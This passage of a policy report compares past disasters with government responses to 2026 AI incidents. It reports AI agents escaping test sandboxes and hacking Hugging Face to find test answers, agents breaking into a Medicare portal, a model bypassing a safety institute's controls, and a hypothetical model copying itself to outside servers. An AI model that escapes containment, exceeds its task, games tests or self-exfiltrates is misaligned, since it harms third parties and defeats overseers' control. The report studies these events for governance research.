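Shared technical standards usually last longer, because regulators build them into their routine work. In March 2011 European Union leaders called for "stress tests" of nuclear plants, and by May regulators had agreed on a common method. Each operator had to assess what would happen to its plant in an extreme earthquake or flood, or if it lost all power and cooling. Regulators from other countries then reviewed the results. Seventeen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine, which are not EU members.

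Governments kept the most divisive questions out of the tests. Germany and Austria wanted the tests to cover terrorist attacks. Britain and France objected, and officials dealt with security separately. The tests also left each national regulator to decide what to fix. As Rafael Grossi told delegates at the 2015 conference he chaired, nearly every non-European country with nuclear plants carried out or promised a similar review.

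Many countries also adopted the same bank rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, had set international standards for bank capital since 1988. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. In 2010 the committee agreed on Basel III, which raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. The committee can't make law, but the United States, the European Union, China, India and most other large financial centres adopted the standard.

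*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, attributes this result largely to institutions that existed before the crisis. The G20, a forum of large economies, gained importance, and governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board. Regulators also understood how losses had spread from bank to bank. Poorer countries had little say in the rules, according to the paper, though the crisis had hurt them too. Some of the apparent convergence was therefore a few governments setting terms for the rest.

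Governments also had a reason to act together on banking that they did not have on nuclear power. If one country alone demands more capital, its banks may lose business to foreign rivals. A common minimum reduces that risk, but governments that accept it can still disagree about other banking rules. Britain, France and Germany all applied Basel III, although they passed very different laws on whether large banks should separate deposits from investment banking. Adoption of Basel III is also incomplete. The committee finished the last part in 2017, and the United States had still not adopted it at the end of 2025.

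### Which rules converge?

These cases suggest that countries often adopt similar technical safety rules and agree to warn each other about accidents, even when they disagree about whether to keep a technology. A government that wants to keep its reactors can use strict safety rules to reassure the public. A government that is closing its reactors still has to run them safely until they shut down, and its country may be downwind of a neighbour's reactors.

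The evidence that countries end up doing the same thing is better for warnings than for safety standards. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations, so most of the world's governments now have the same formal duty to warn of an accident. The OECD NEA also found that safety requirements generally rose after Fukushima, but this may not have narrowed the gaps between countries. Two regulators can also run the same safety test and order different repairs, so a common test does not guarantee the same protection.

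Countries also fail to converge on some technical rules. The Swiss amendment, a technical safety rule, failed because it could have left owners of old plants with large bills. Compulsory peer review failed because governments saw inspections as a matter of sovereignty, and a European diplomat also used that argument against the Swiss amendment, according to elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*.

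Rivalry between countries can break up even a narrow technical consensus. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release treated water from Fukushima Daiichi into the sea met international safety standards. The European Union and China had access to the same measurements and the same expert body, but in August the EU lifted the last restrictions it had imposed on Japanese food after the accident, while China banned all Japanese seafood. China began to lift its ban in June 2025 but stopped imports again that November, during a dispute with Japan over Taiwan.

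These cases are consistent with a narrower version of the pattern. Governments tend to converge on a technical rule they can enforce themselves if the rule is cheap or if they would lose business by adopting it alone. They are much less likely to converge if foreigners will inspect the results, if the rule is expensive for existing plants, or if one government can use the issue against another.

### Norman's five conditions

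People who write about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Ben Norman, who writes about AI governance, has examined past disasters to see when warning shots lead to international agreements. He proposes five conditions: a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the politics of the main countries are aligned, and a solution is ready. He also counts the discovery of the ozone hole as a warning shot, although it was a scientific finding rather than an accident.

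The table gives a rough scoring of three of Norman's main cases, with Fukushima added as a comparison.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing institution** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Clear cause** | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| **Harm across borders** | No | Yes | Yes | Little |
| **Aligned politics** | Partly | Yes | Yes, after long talks | No |
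| **Ready solution** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, but costly |
| **Result** | Voluntary guidelines | Two treaties | Binding limits on chemicals | Voluntary plan |

Norman's strongest argument is that a shared institution helped countries agree in 1986. He doubts that the Soviet Union would have attended a conference called by Western governments, or that those governments would have trusted one called by Moscow. Both sides already belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties. But the agency also existed in 1979 and 2011, when no treaty followed, so although an institution can speed up an agreement, it isn't enough to produce one.

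Wilkinson and colleagues describe a case without such an institution. In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any body with jurisdiction. Governments later blamed a group linked to North Korea, which created another obstacle, because a state accused of an attack is unlikely to join a treaty against such attacks.

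Harm across borders is the explanation best supported by the nuclear cases, because it distinguishes Chernobyl from the other two accidents. After Three Mile Island, three governments proposed a treaty. No quick agreement followed, but the resulting guidelines helped prepare the treaties of 1986 and were part of the ready solution that Norman credits for them. Norman is therefore not quite right to see Three Mile Island as a domestic problem that gave other countries no reason to seek a treaty.

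The ozone hole fits the list less well than it seems to. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Every country has since joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

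Governments signed the Vienna Convention, a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. The discovery therefore can't have caused that agreement, though it probably helped to produce the later limits on CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. The cause of the hole was still unclear when governments signed the Protocol. Scientists had good reasons to suspect CFCs, but the flights over Antarctica that produced the most persuasive measurements were still under way.

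The solution was only partly ready as well. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and expanded it again only in 1986. Substitutes for many uses were not yet on sale when governments signed, contrary to Norman's claim that DuPont had developed profitable alternatives. The protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, over more than a decade. Governments tightened it later, and in 1990 they added a fund to help poorer countries comply. A modest first step that governments could strengthen may have mattered more than a finished solution.

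Norman says he chose well-documented cases that people often mention in debates about AI. He deliberately included some that led to little cooperation, which is better than studying only successes. But well-known cases still make cooperation seem more likely than it is, as they do with national reforms, because an event that met most of the conditions and produced no treaty would probably be obscure.

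One such event happened in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The cause was clear, the harm crossed a border, and the United Nations had a committee on outer space. Yet governments did not adopt principles on nuclear power in space until 1992, and those principles are not binding. Norman could reply that Cold War politics were not aligned, but they were not obviously better aligned in the spring of 1986, when the Soviet Union had just concealed the worst reactor accident in history.

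That reply would show why aligned politics is the weakest of the five conditions. If the only evidence of aligned politics is that governments reached an agreement, the condition can't explain the agreement. It would need a measure available before the event, such as whether the most powerful countries have already proposed or voted for a similar rule. By that measure, the United States favoured an emergency treaty after Three Mile Island and opposed compulsory inspections after Fukushima.

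Wilkinson and colleagues, drawing on different cases, also list existing institutions and a clear problem as conditions. They add that the harm should fall equally on all major powers, so that none can treat it as a rival's misfortune. This is plausible, but Chernobyl did far more damage in Europe than in the United States, and China had no banking collapse in 2008 but adopted Basel III. Unequal harm may be less of an obstacle when the rule is useful to everyone.

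Norman describes his conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model, and the cases support no more than that. The cases also suggest another condition: how much control governments would give up, and how much money they would spend, by accepting the proposed rule. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima, the IAEA was available and the causes were clear enough to act on, but governments accepted only a duty to warn each other about accidents and refused to be required to let each other into their nuclear plants.

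## How have governments reacted to the same AI incidents so far?

Governments have mostly reacted to the AI incidents of 2026 with laws, institutions and arguments they already had. American states used consumer law, the White House asked companies for promises, and China repeated warnings about loss of control it first published in 2024. Australia has moved closer to a new law after an AI agent broke into one of its government websites.

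In the main case, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. AI agents are programs that use AI models and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.

### The break-in and the disclosures after it

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI's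 staff had not told the agents to do this and did not notice for several days.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* lists the further incidents that OpenAI and three other companies disclosed over the next two months.

| Made public | Company | What its AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Hacked three organisations during tests |
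| 5 August | Meta | Reached the internet during a test and hacked a company |
| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies in May during tests |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Broke into an Australian health statistics portal in June |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Used US government websites in unexpected ways, with no sign of a breach |

The OpenAI case is more alarming than the Anthropic case. Anthropic's models were told to break into a machine in a fictional exercise, but they attacked real organisations instead. That was a dangerous mistake, though the models were still attempting the task they had been given. The OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

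The incidents are also connected. The security start-up Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked outside companies, and it traced Meta's case to a test-environment fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. Several break-ins with one cause are weaker evidence of a general danger than the same number of unrelated ones.

### How well does it fit the definition?

The break-in was sudden in Birkland's sense, because politicians, general reporters and the public did not expect it. Some people at OpenAI had more warning, and the company has admitted that it saw models escaping the test environment in late May and let the test continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An event can still be a focusing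 event if experts foresaw it, but their foresight makes it much easier to blame the company.

The event seemed less uncommon as more cases became known. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" in July, but by November California was alleging that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. One industry-wide count is in the tens of thousands, presumably because it uses a much looser definition. Repeated incidents do not seem to have reduced attention in the first few months, since investigators widened their inquiries as new cases came out.

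The break-in did little direct harm, but like Three Mile Island, it qualifies as a focusing event because it revealed that something worse was possible. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*. The harm was also concentrated, but the victim, Hugging Face, was unusual because it is an AI company itself. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that he instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the models had done. A company that wants computing power from OpenAI is much less likely to campaign for strict laws than the people who demanded a handgun ban after Dunblane were.

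Meanwhile, the industry organised within days. On 24 July, dozens of companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefence.

The episode least fits the last part of the definition, which is that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time. Companies knew about several of the incidents long before anyone else. Google did not confirm its May hacks until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. But OpenAI's announcement of 21 July reached every government at once, so it is a reasonable basis for comparing countries.

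The Australian case is the best documented. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, and the public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in.

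The company caused most of that delay, but the government added to it. OpenAI knew about the breach at least six weeks before the public did, and ministers knew several days before. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

Together, the incidents resemble the long-running crises that DeLeo and colleagues describe more than a single event like an oil spill. In such crises, each new event gives politicians another chance to act, so it is hard to tell which event a government was reacting to. A measure adopted in late September could be a response to the Hugging Face incident, Google's admission, the Medicare breach or all three.

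### American states sued and the White House asked for promises

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to the company. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI keep all its records of the incident, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

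Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Dempsey notes that Bonta's subpoena covered "incidents", in the plural.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled people about its safety practices and that its experiments are a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted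 each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for a company that was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of users misled. Even so, the court orders would probably matter more than the fines.

The states didn't need new laws for this. They used statutes written for ordinary business fraud, so they could act while Congress was still discussing bills. West Germany's states and towns also acted on their own after Chernobyl.

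The two sides disagree about what kind of failure it was. Bonta says OpenAI broke its promises. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its explanation had changed since July. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. The later explanation is more worrying because stronger barriers around a test would not fix the problem. But it also spreads the blame to OpenAI's rivals, which train their models in similar ways.

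The federal government moved more slowly and, for the most part, more gently. Two days after the announcement, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry during the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

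President Trump's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's official answer to the incidents and refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility. The same day, Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

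The accord is best seen as a commitment of the kind Øvald thinks an agenda window often produces. Self-policing has some value, but when the nuclear industry began its own inspections after Three Mile Island, federal requirements were also tightened. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents will produce no federal law. By early December only four and a half months had passed since the disclosure, and even the Oil Pollution Act took seventeen. Dempsey suspects that a lot of the activity "may be churn", although he thinks some could have real force.

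### China's warnings came before the break-in

Chinese authorities were warning about AI escaping control before the incidents, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) shows. In September 2024, the country's internet regulator oversaw an AI safety framework that included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. An expanded version in September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

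At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control." The speech is weak evidence of a reaction to that month's break-in, because the principle was already in the framework.

AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September 2026, warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether this could take it beyond human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The release date is weak evidence of a reaction to the incidents, because the two earlier versions also came out in September. The wording is better evidence that official concern has grown, since the 2024 version described a danger that nobody could rule out and the 2026 version described a trend that had already begun. But the new passage would make sense even if the Hugging Face attack had never happened,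 because AI systems that speed up AI research are a different worry from agents that break into websites.

Chinese officials also drew a lesson about the United States. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a research model it never released, so Chen was warning about a different risk, that people might use American technology against China. A government can fear that without believing that AI is hard to control.

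When Anthropic called for slower AI development, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has rejected some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. These reactions can fit the framework, because an official can believe that AI might escape control and still suspect that an American company's proposal to slow down would preserve an American lead.

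Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, offered a different reason for the gap between the two countries. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the "type of risk" that Americans were debating. Chinese developers, he said, "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he added that a balance was needed. On this view, China's less advanced AI keeps it far from the danger, much as geography kept Britain far from earthquakes in 2011, except that Chinese developers are trying to make their AI more advanced.

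One problem with Xu's argument is that a Chinese model has already bypassed the controls of a test environment. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, did so in August at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Thorbecke names an American firm, Frontier Security, as the tester, so there may have been two such cases. Another problem is that China may not be far behind. Perrigo reports that open models are widely thought to trail the closed OpenAI models behind the attack by three to six months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so by that estimate China could have models of similar ability between October 2026 and January 2027.

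The third problem is that a country can learn from another country's accident. European regulators tested their own reactors after Fukushima. Xu also speaks for a company rather than the government, and that company sells AI chips and would profit from faster development.

The break-in supported opposite views of open-weight models. Many AI safety advocates concluded that such models would be dangerous once they caught up, because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. Chinese developers could point out that Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. But the dispute does not divide neatly by country. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the July letter defending open models, and OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not sign.

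Chinese state media have reported the American incidents. Xinhua, the state news agency, plainly described California's lawsuit, including OpenAI's promises of better safeguards. That report was in English, for foreign readers, so it isn't evidence of what people in China were told. It also concerned an American company's failure, and publicising that does Chinese leaders no harm. Like the 737 MAX crashes, the case is weak evidence of how they would treat a serious failure by a Chinese developer.

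### Australia, Europe and Britain

Australia had the most direct reason to act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" when he revealed the Medicare breach (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*), and he complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. The OpenAI agent retrieved some non-public data, but the government and OpenAI both said it had not reached personal records. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by agencies. According to Information Age, it also gave the Labor government "more fuel" for an AI safety law in 2027, which suggests some ministers already wanted one.

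These reactions are not a fair test of whether countries react more strongly when a disaster is close to them. Australia was the victim of the incident it reacted to, which was not the one that started the American investigations. No foreign government had lost anything at Hugging Face. A fair test would compare how several governments at different distances responded to the same break-in.

The European Union had the most specific law but may not have been able to use it. Its AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and Constantin notes that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames, because it was for internal use only. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was also not due to begin until 2 August, after the attack. California's broad and much older rules against unfair business practices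 turned out to be easier to apply than the AI Act.

Britain had neither kind of law ready to use against OpenAI. It did have the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The institute can discover that a model evades controls, as it reportedly did with Kimi K3, but it has no legal power to make the developer fix the problem or withdraw the model.

| Government | In place before 21 July 2026 | Response to the incidents, or later measure |
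|---|---|---|
| US states | Consumer protection and nuisance laws | Demands and subpoenas from August, then California's lawsuit in November |
| US federal government | General consumer protection powers | Voluntary accord in September, subpoenas confirmed in October |
| China | Loss-of-control warnings from 2024, agent guidelines from May 2026 | Third version of the safety framework in September |
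| Australia | An AI Safety Institute | Taskforce, rapid review, and a law planned for 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act | Uncertain whether the act covers the model |

The table shows why ranking these governments by how much they reacted would be misleading. China changed little after July partly because it had already published rules for agents, while the American states did a great deal partly because they had so little federal law to rely on.

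### A channel for AI incidents

The clearest joint response came from the United States and China. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The White House text, published on 25 September, calls the subject "super intelligence" and says the next exchange will take place by November. The text from China's State Council, published the next day, calls the subject "AI" and says the exchange will take place in November.

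Like the early notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl, a channel for reporting incidents places few demands on governments, and neither side has to let the other inspect its laboratories. Unlike the treaty, however, the announcement in Washington did not specify what a government has to report.

Thorbecke doubts the channel will do much. She recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the Pentagon tried a crisis line and Beijing declined the call. She also objects that a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly.

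The incidents of 2026 suggest another weakness, which is that a government can pass on only what it knows. OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face and almost two months to record the one on Medicare, and it then waited about another month before telling Australia. Unless companies must report quickly to their own governments, the channel could be open and staffed while governments have no information to share through it.

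It is also uncertain how much the break-in influenced the agreement. The two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI was already on the agenda for September, and the summit also covered tariffs, coal and pandas. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

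### Other reasons to act

Several other events in 2026 could have produced the same reactions. Earlier in the year, new models had proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Dempsey names as part of the background to the American response. These capabilities explain Chen Yixin's warning better than the break-in does. AI companies were also warning about the dangers of AI. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its researchers warned publicly that AI could escape human control.

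American politicians also faced elections on 3 November, when voters chose a new Congress and many states chose an attorney general. That could help explain why so many attorneys general wanted to be seen acting in August and September. It explains California's lawsuit less well, because Bonta filed it 13 days after the vote. When California sued, at least eight states already had separate cases against OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT had harmed children and other users.

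The dates help only a little in separating these causes. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and only four days after the company disclosed that its agents had been using US government websites. In those four days OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of a new one. The accord therefore looks more like a response to the whole series of events than to the break-in alone. The break-in very probably caused the letter from the 15 states, which came within two weeks of the announcement, discussed Hugging Face by name, and preceded most of the other disclosures.

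We also can't infer from lawsuits, speeches and frameworks whether the public in these countries became more worried. To find out, we would need polls with the same question in several countries before and after July, like those Bauer and colleagues used for Fukushima. With a single poll from the autumn, we couldn't separate the effects of the break-in, the companies' warnings and an election campaign.

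### Grok and the sexualised images

Governments reacted faster to an earlier case, which involved a different kind of harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children, and often posted them publicly.

| Government | Reaction in January 2026 |
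|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January: blocks Grok |
| Malaysia | 11 January: blocks Grok |
| Britain | 12 January: the regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| United States | 12 January: the defence secretary says the Pentagon will use Grok. 13 January: the Senate passes a bill to let victims of such images sue. 14 January: California opens an investigation |
| European Union | 26 January: the Commission opens formal proceedings against X |

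The Philippines also blocked Grok in the middle of the month. These governments broadly agreed that the images were unacceptable and differed mainly in the remedy. Indonesia and Malaysia have strict laws against pornography and had blocked websites many times before, so a block was the obvious first step. In Britain and the EU, new online safety laws gave regulators a procedure that begins with an investigation. Britain also hurried to bring into force a ban, passed by parliament in 2025, on creating such images, so the work was nearly done before the scandal, as with the Oil Pollution Act.

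US authorities again reacted in different ways. The United States was the only country in the table where xAI was a domestic company. The Pentagon continued to adopt xAI's product while senators and California's attorney general responded to the victims.

The Grok incident fits the definition of a focusing event better than the Hugging Face break-in does in one important respect. The images were public, so regulators, reporters and victims could all see them at about the same time, without waiting for a company to search its records. The victims were also ordinary people in many countries, and existing laws treated what was done to them as a wrong, so officials did not first have to decide whether AI was escaping human control.

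The sharpest difference between countries, that some blocked access and others did not, was temporary. X restricted the image tools in stages during January. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after the company added safeguards. The Philippines restored access at about the same time, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises. The British and European investigations were still under way.

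## What does this research predict for a more serious AI incident?

After a more serious AI incident, the country where people were hurt would very probably tighten some of its rules. The United States and China might well agree to warn each other about similar incidents, but would be much less likely to agree on limits to AI development. Past disasters support the domestic forecast better than the international one, but they don't provide a reliable percentage for either.

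A "more serious" incident here means one that kills people, stops an essential service, or leaves AI systems running after people have tried to shut them down.

### Four conditions that would change the reaction

In the tables below, "good" support means that several kinds of case agree, "moderate" means that the cases are few or conflict, and "weak" means that the prediction rests mainly on reasoning.

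| Condition | Prediction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the harm falls** | People react most strongly where the harm is, and their government is the likeliest to write new rules | Moderate: mass shootings fit, but after Fukushima it was Germany that closed its reactors for good |
| **Whose system caused it** | A government acts faster against a foreign company than against one of its own | Moderate: the 737 MAX and Grok mostly fit, but California sued OpenAI |
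| **How clear the cause is** | Agreement on the cause makes reform more likely | Moderate: Columbine fits, but Hurka's 17 shootings mostly don't |
| **Whether holding back helps a rival** | A government that fears falling behind accepts a duty to warn but refuses limits on development | Weak: no past case tests it directly |

A clear cause probably helps reformers, but they can sometimes succeed without one. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to an effective moratorium across the EU. Mad cow disease contributed to this opposition, as did the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which scientists announced in those years. People angry about an AI disaster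 could likewise turn against a product that had little to do with it.

Investigators would also have to decide what counts as the cause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. It cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of which the compilers attributed to malicious actors. When there is a criminal to arrest, a government that would rather not regulate the technology can easily pursue the criminal instead.

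### When would a government hold back?

*Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will keep racing to develop AI even if catastrophe is likely, because they all share the risk but only the winner gets the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead rivals to a moratorium, as they come to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI.

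An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose two countries would each lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. Without a catastrophe, a country that races alone gains 20 points and its rival loses 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning or losing, so the average is zero. If neither races, nothing changes. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one country races or both do. The table gives the average result for one of the countries.

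| Chance of catastrophe | Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race | +8 | −10 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | −28 |
| 30% | Race | −16 | −30 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | −44 |

If the rival races, racing is always the better choice, which is the Lowy argument. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when the chance of catastrophe is below one in six. So an alarming incident would not make either country stop alone, but if it raised both countries' estimates of the risk above that level, it could give each a reason to keep a deal it would otherwise have reason to break.

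For both governments to hold back, each would still have to believe that the chance of catastrophe is above 17 per cent. If an incident raises one government's estimate to 30 per cent but leaves the other's at 10, the second will keep racing. They would also have to trust each other. At a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 47 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could provide that confidence, but governments refused to make nuclear safety inspections compulsory after Fukushima.

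The example makes the pessimistic assumption that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If a slower race is safer, a frightened government has some reason to hold back even if the other country does not.

### Harm in the United States from an American system

Suppose an American company's AI agents shut down hospital computers in several states for a week. Patients die, and the company's records show that nobody told the agents to shut the computers down. The company and the victims are both American and the cause is fairly clear, but many officials think slowing AI development would help China.

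The closest precedent for a serious AI incident is the criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. In May 2021 hackers attacked the company's billing systems, and it stopped the pipeline, which led to queues and panic buying. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares this with a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack in Ukraine did more technical damage but made little impression outside the security community. The comparison suggests that disruption to daily life attracts more attention than technical sophistication, though a blackout in the United States would surely have attracted Americans' attention too.

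Reform after a more serious AI incident would probably start with narrow measures, as it did after the pipeline attack. Within three weeks of that attack, federal officials used existing powers to make pipeline companies report cyberattacks, and in March 2022 Congress passed a law extending the requirement to other essential industries. The government would probably also try to keep the AI industry going, as it did with Boeing.

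| Outcome | Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | Months of hearings and heavy coverage | Good | Coverage returns to its earlier level within a month |
| **Risk perception** | Worry rises among Americans of most political views. Chinese officials mainly blame American companies | Moderate | Polls with the same question before and after show no rise, or Chinese officials say their own models have the same flaw |
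| **Domestic rules** | States and agencies act within weeks. Congress passes a law on reporting, testing or liability within two years, but does not halt development | Moderate | Congress passes nothing in two years, or it bans the training of more advanced models |
| **International agreements** | The two governments specify what to report through their incident channel | Weak | They accept limits on development or foreign inspectors within two years |

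The domestic prediction would change if a foreign state had used the agents as a weapon. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that people would be angry at that state instead of the technology. Congress would probably find it easier to pay for better AI defences than to restrict the company that made the agents.

### A contained failure in China that foreigners learn of late

Suppose a Chinese company's most advanced model copies itself to outside servers. Staff delete the copies within four days, and foreign governments find out five months later. Nobody has been hurt, outsiders have only fragments of the evidence, and each side suspects the other of using safety as an excuse to gain an advantage.

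Chinese officials would probably act without much publicity. After the Wenzhou train crash, they tried to limit coverage while changing railway policy, and an AI failure inside a company's servers would be much easier to hide than a train crash.

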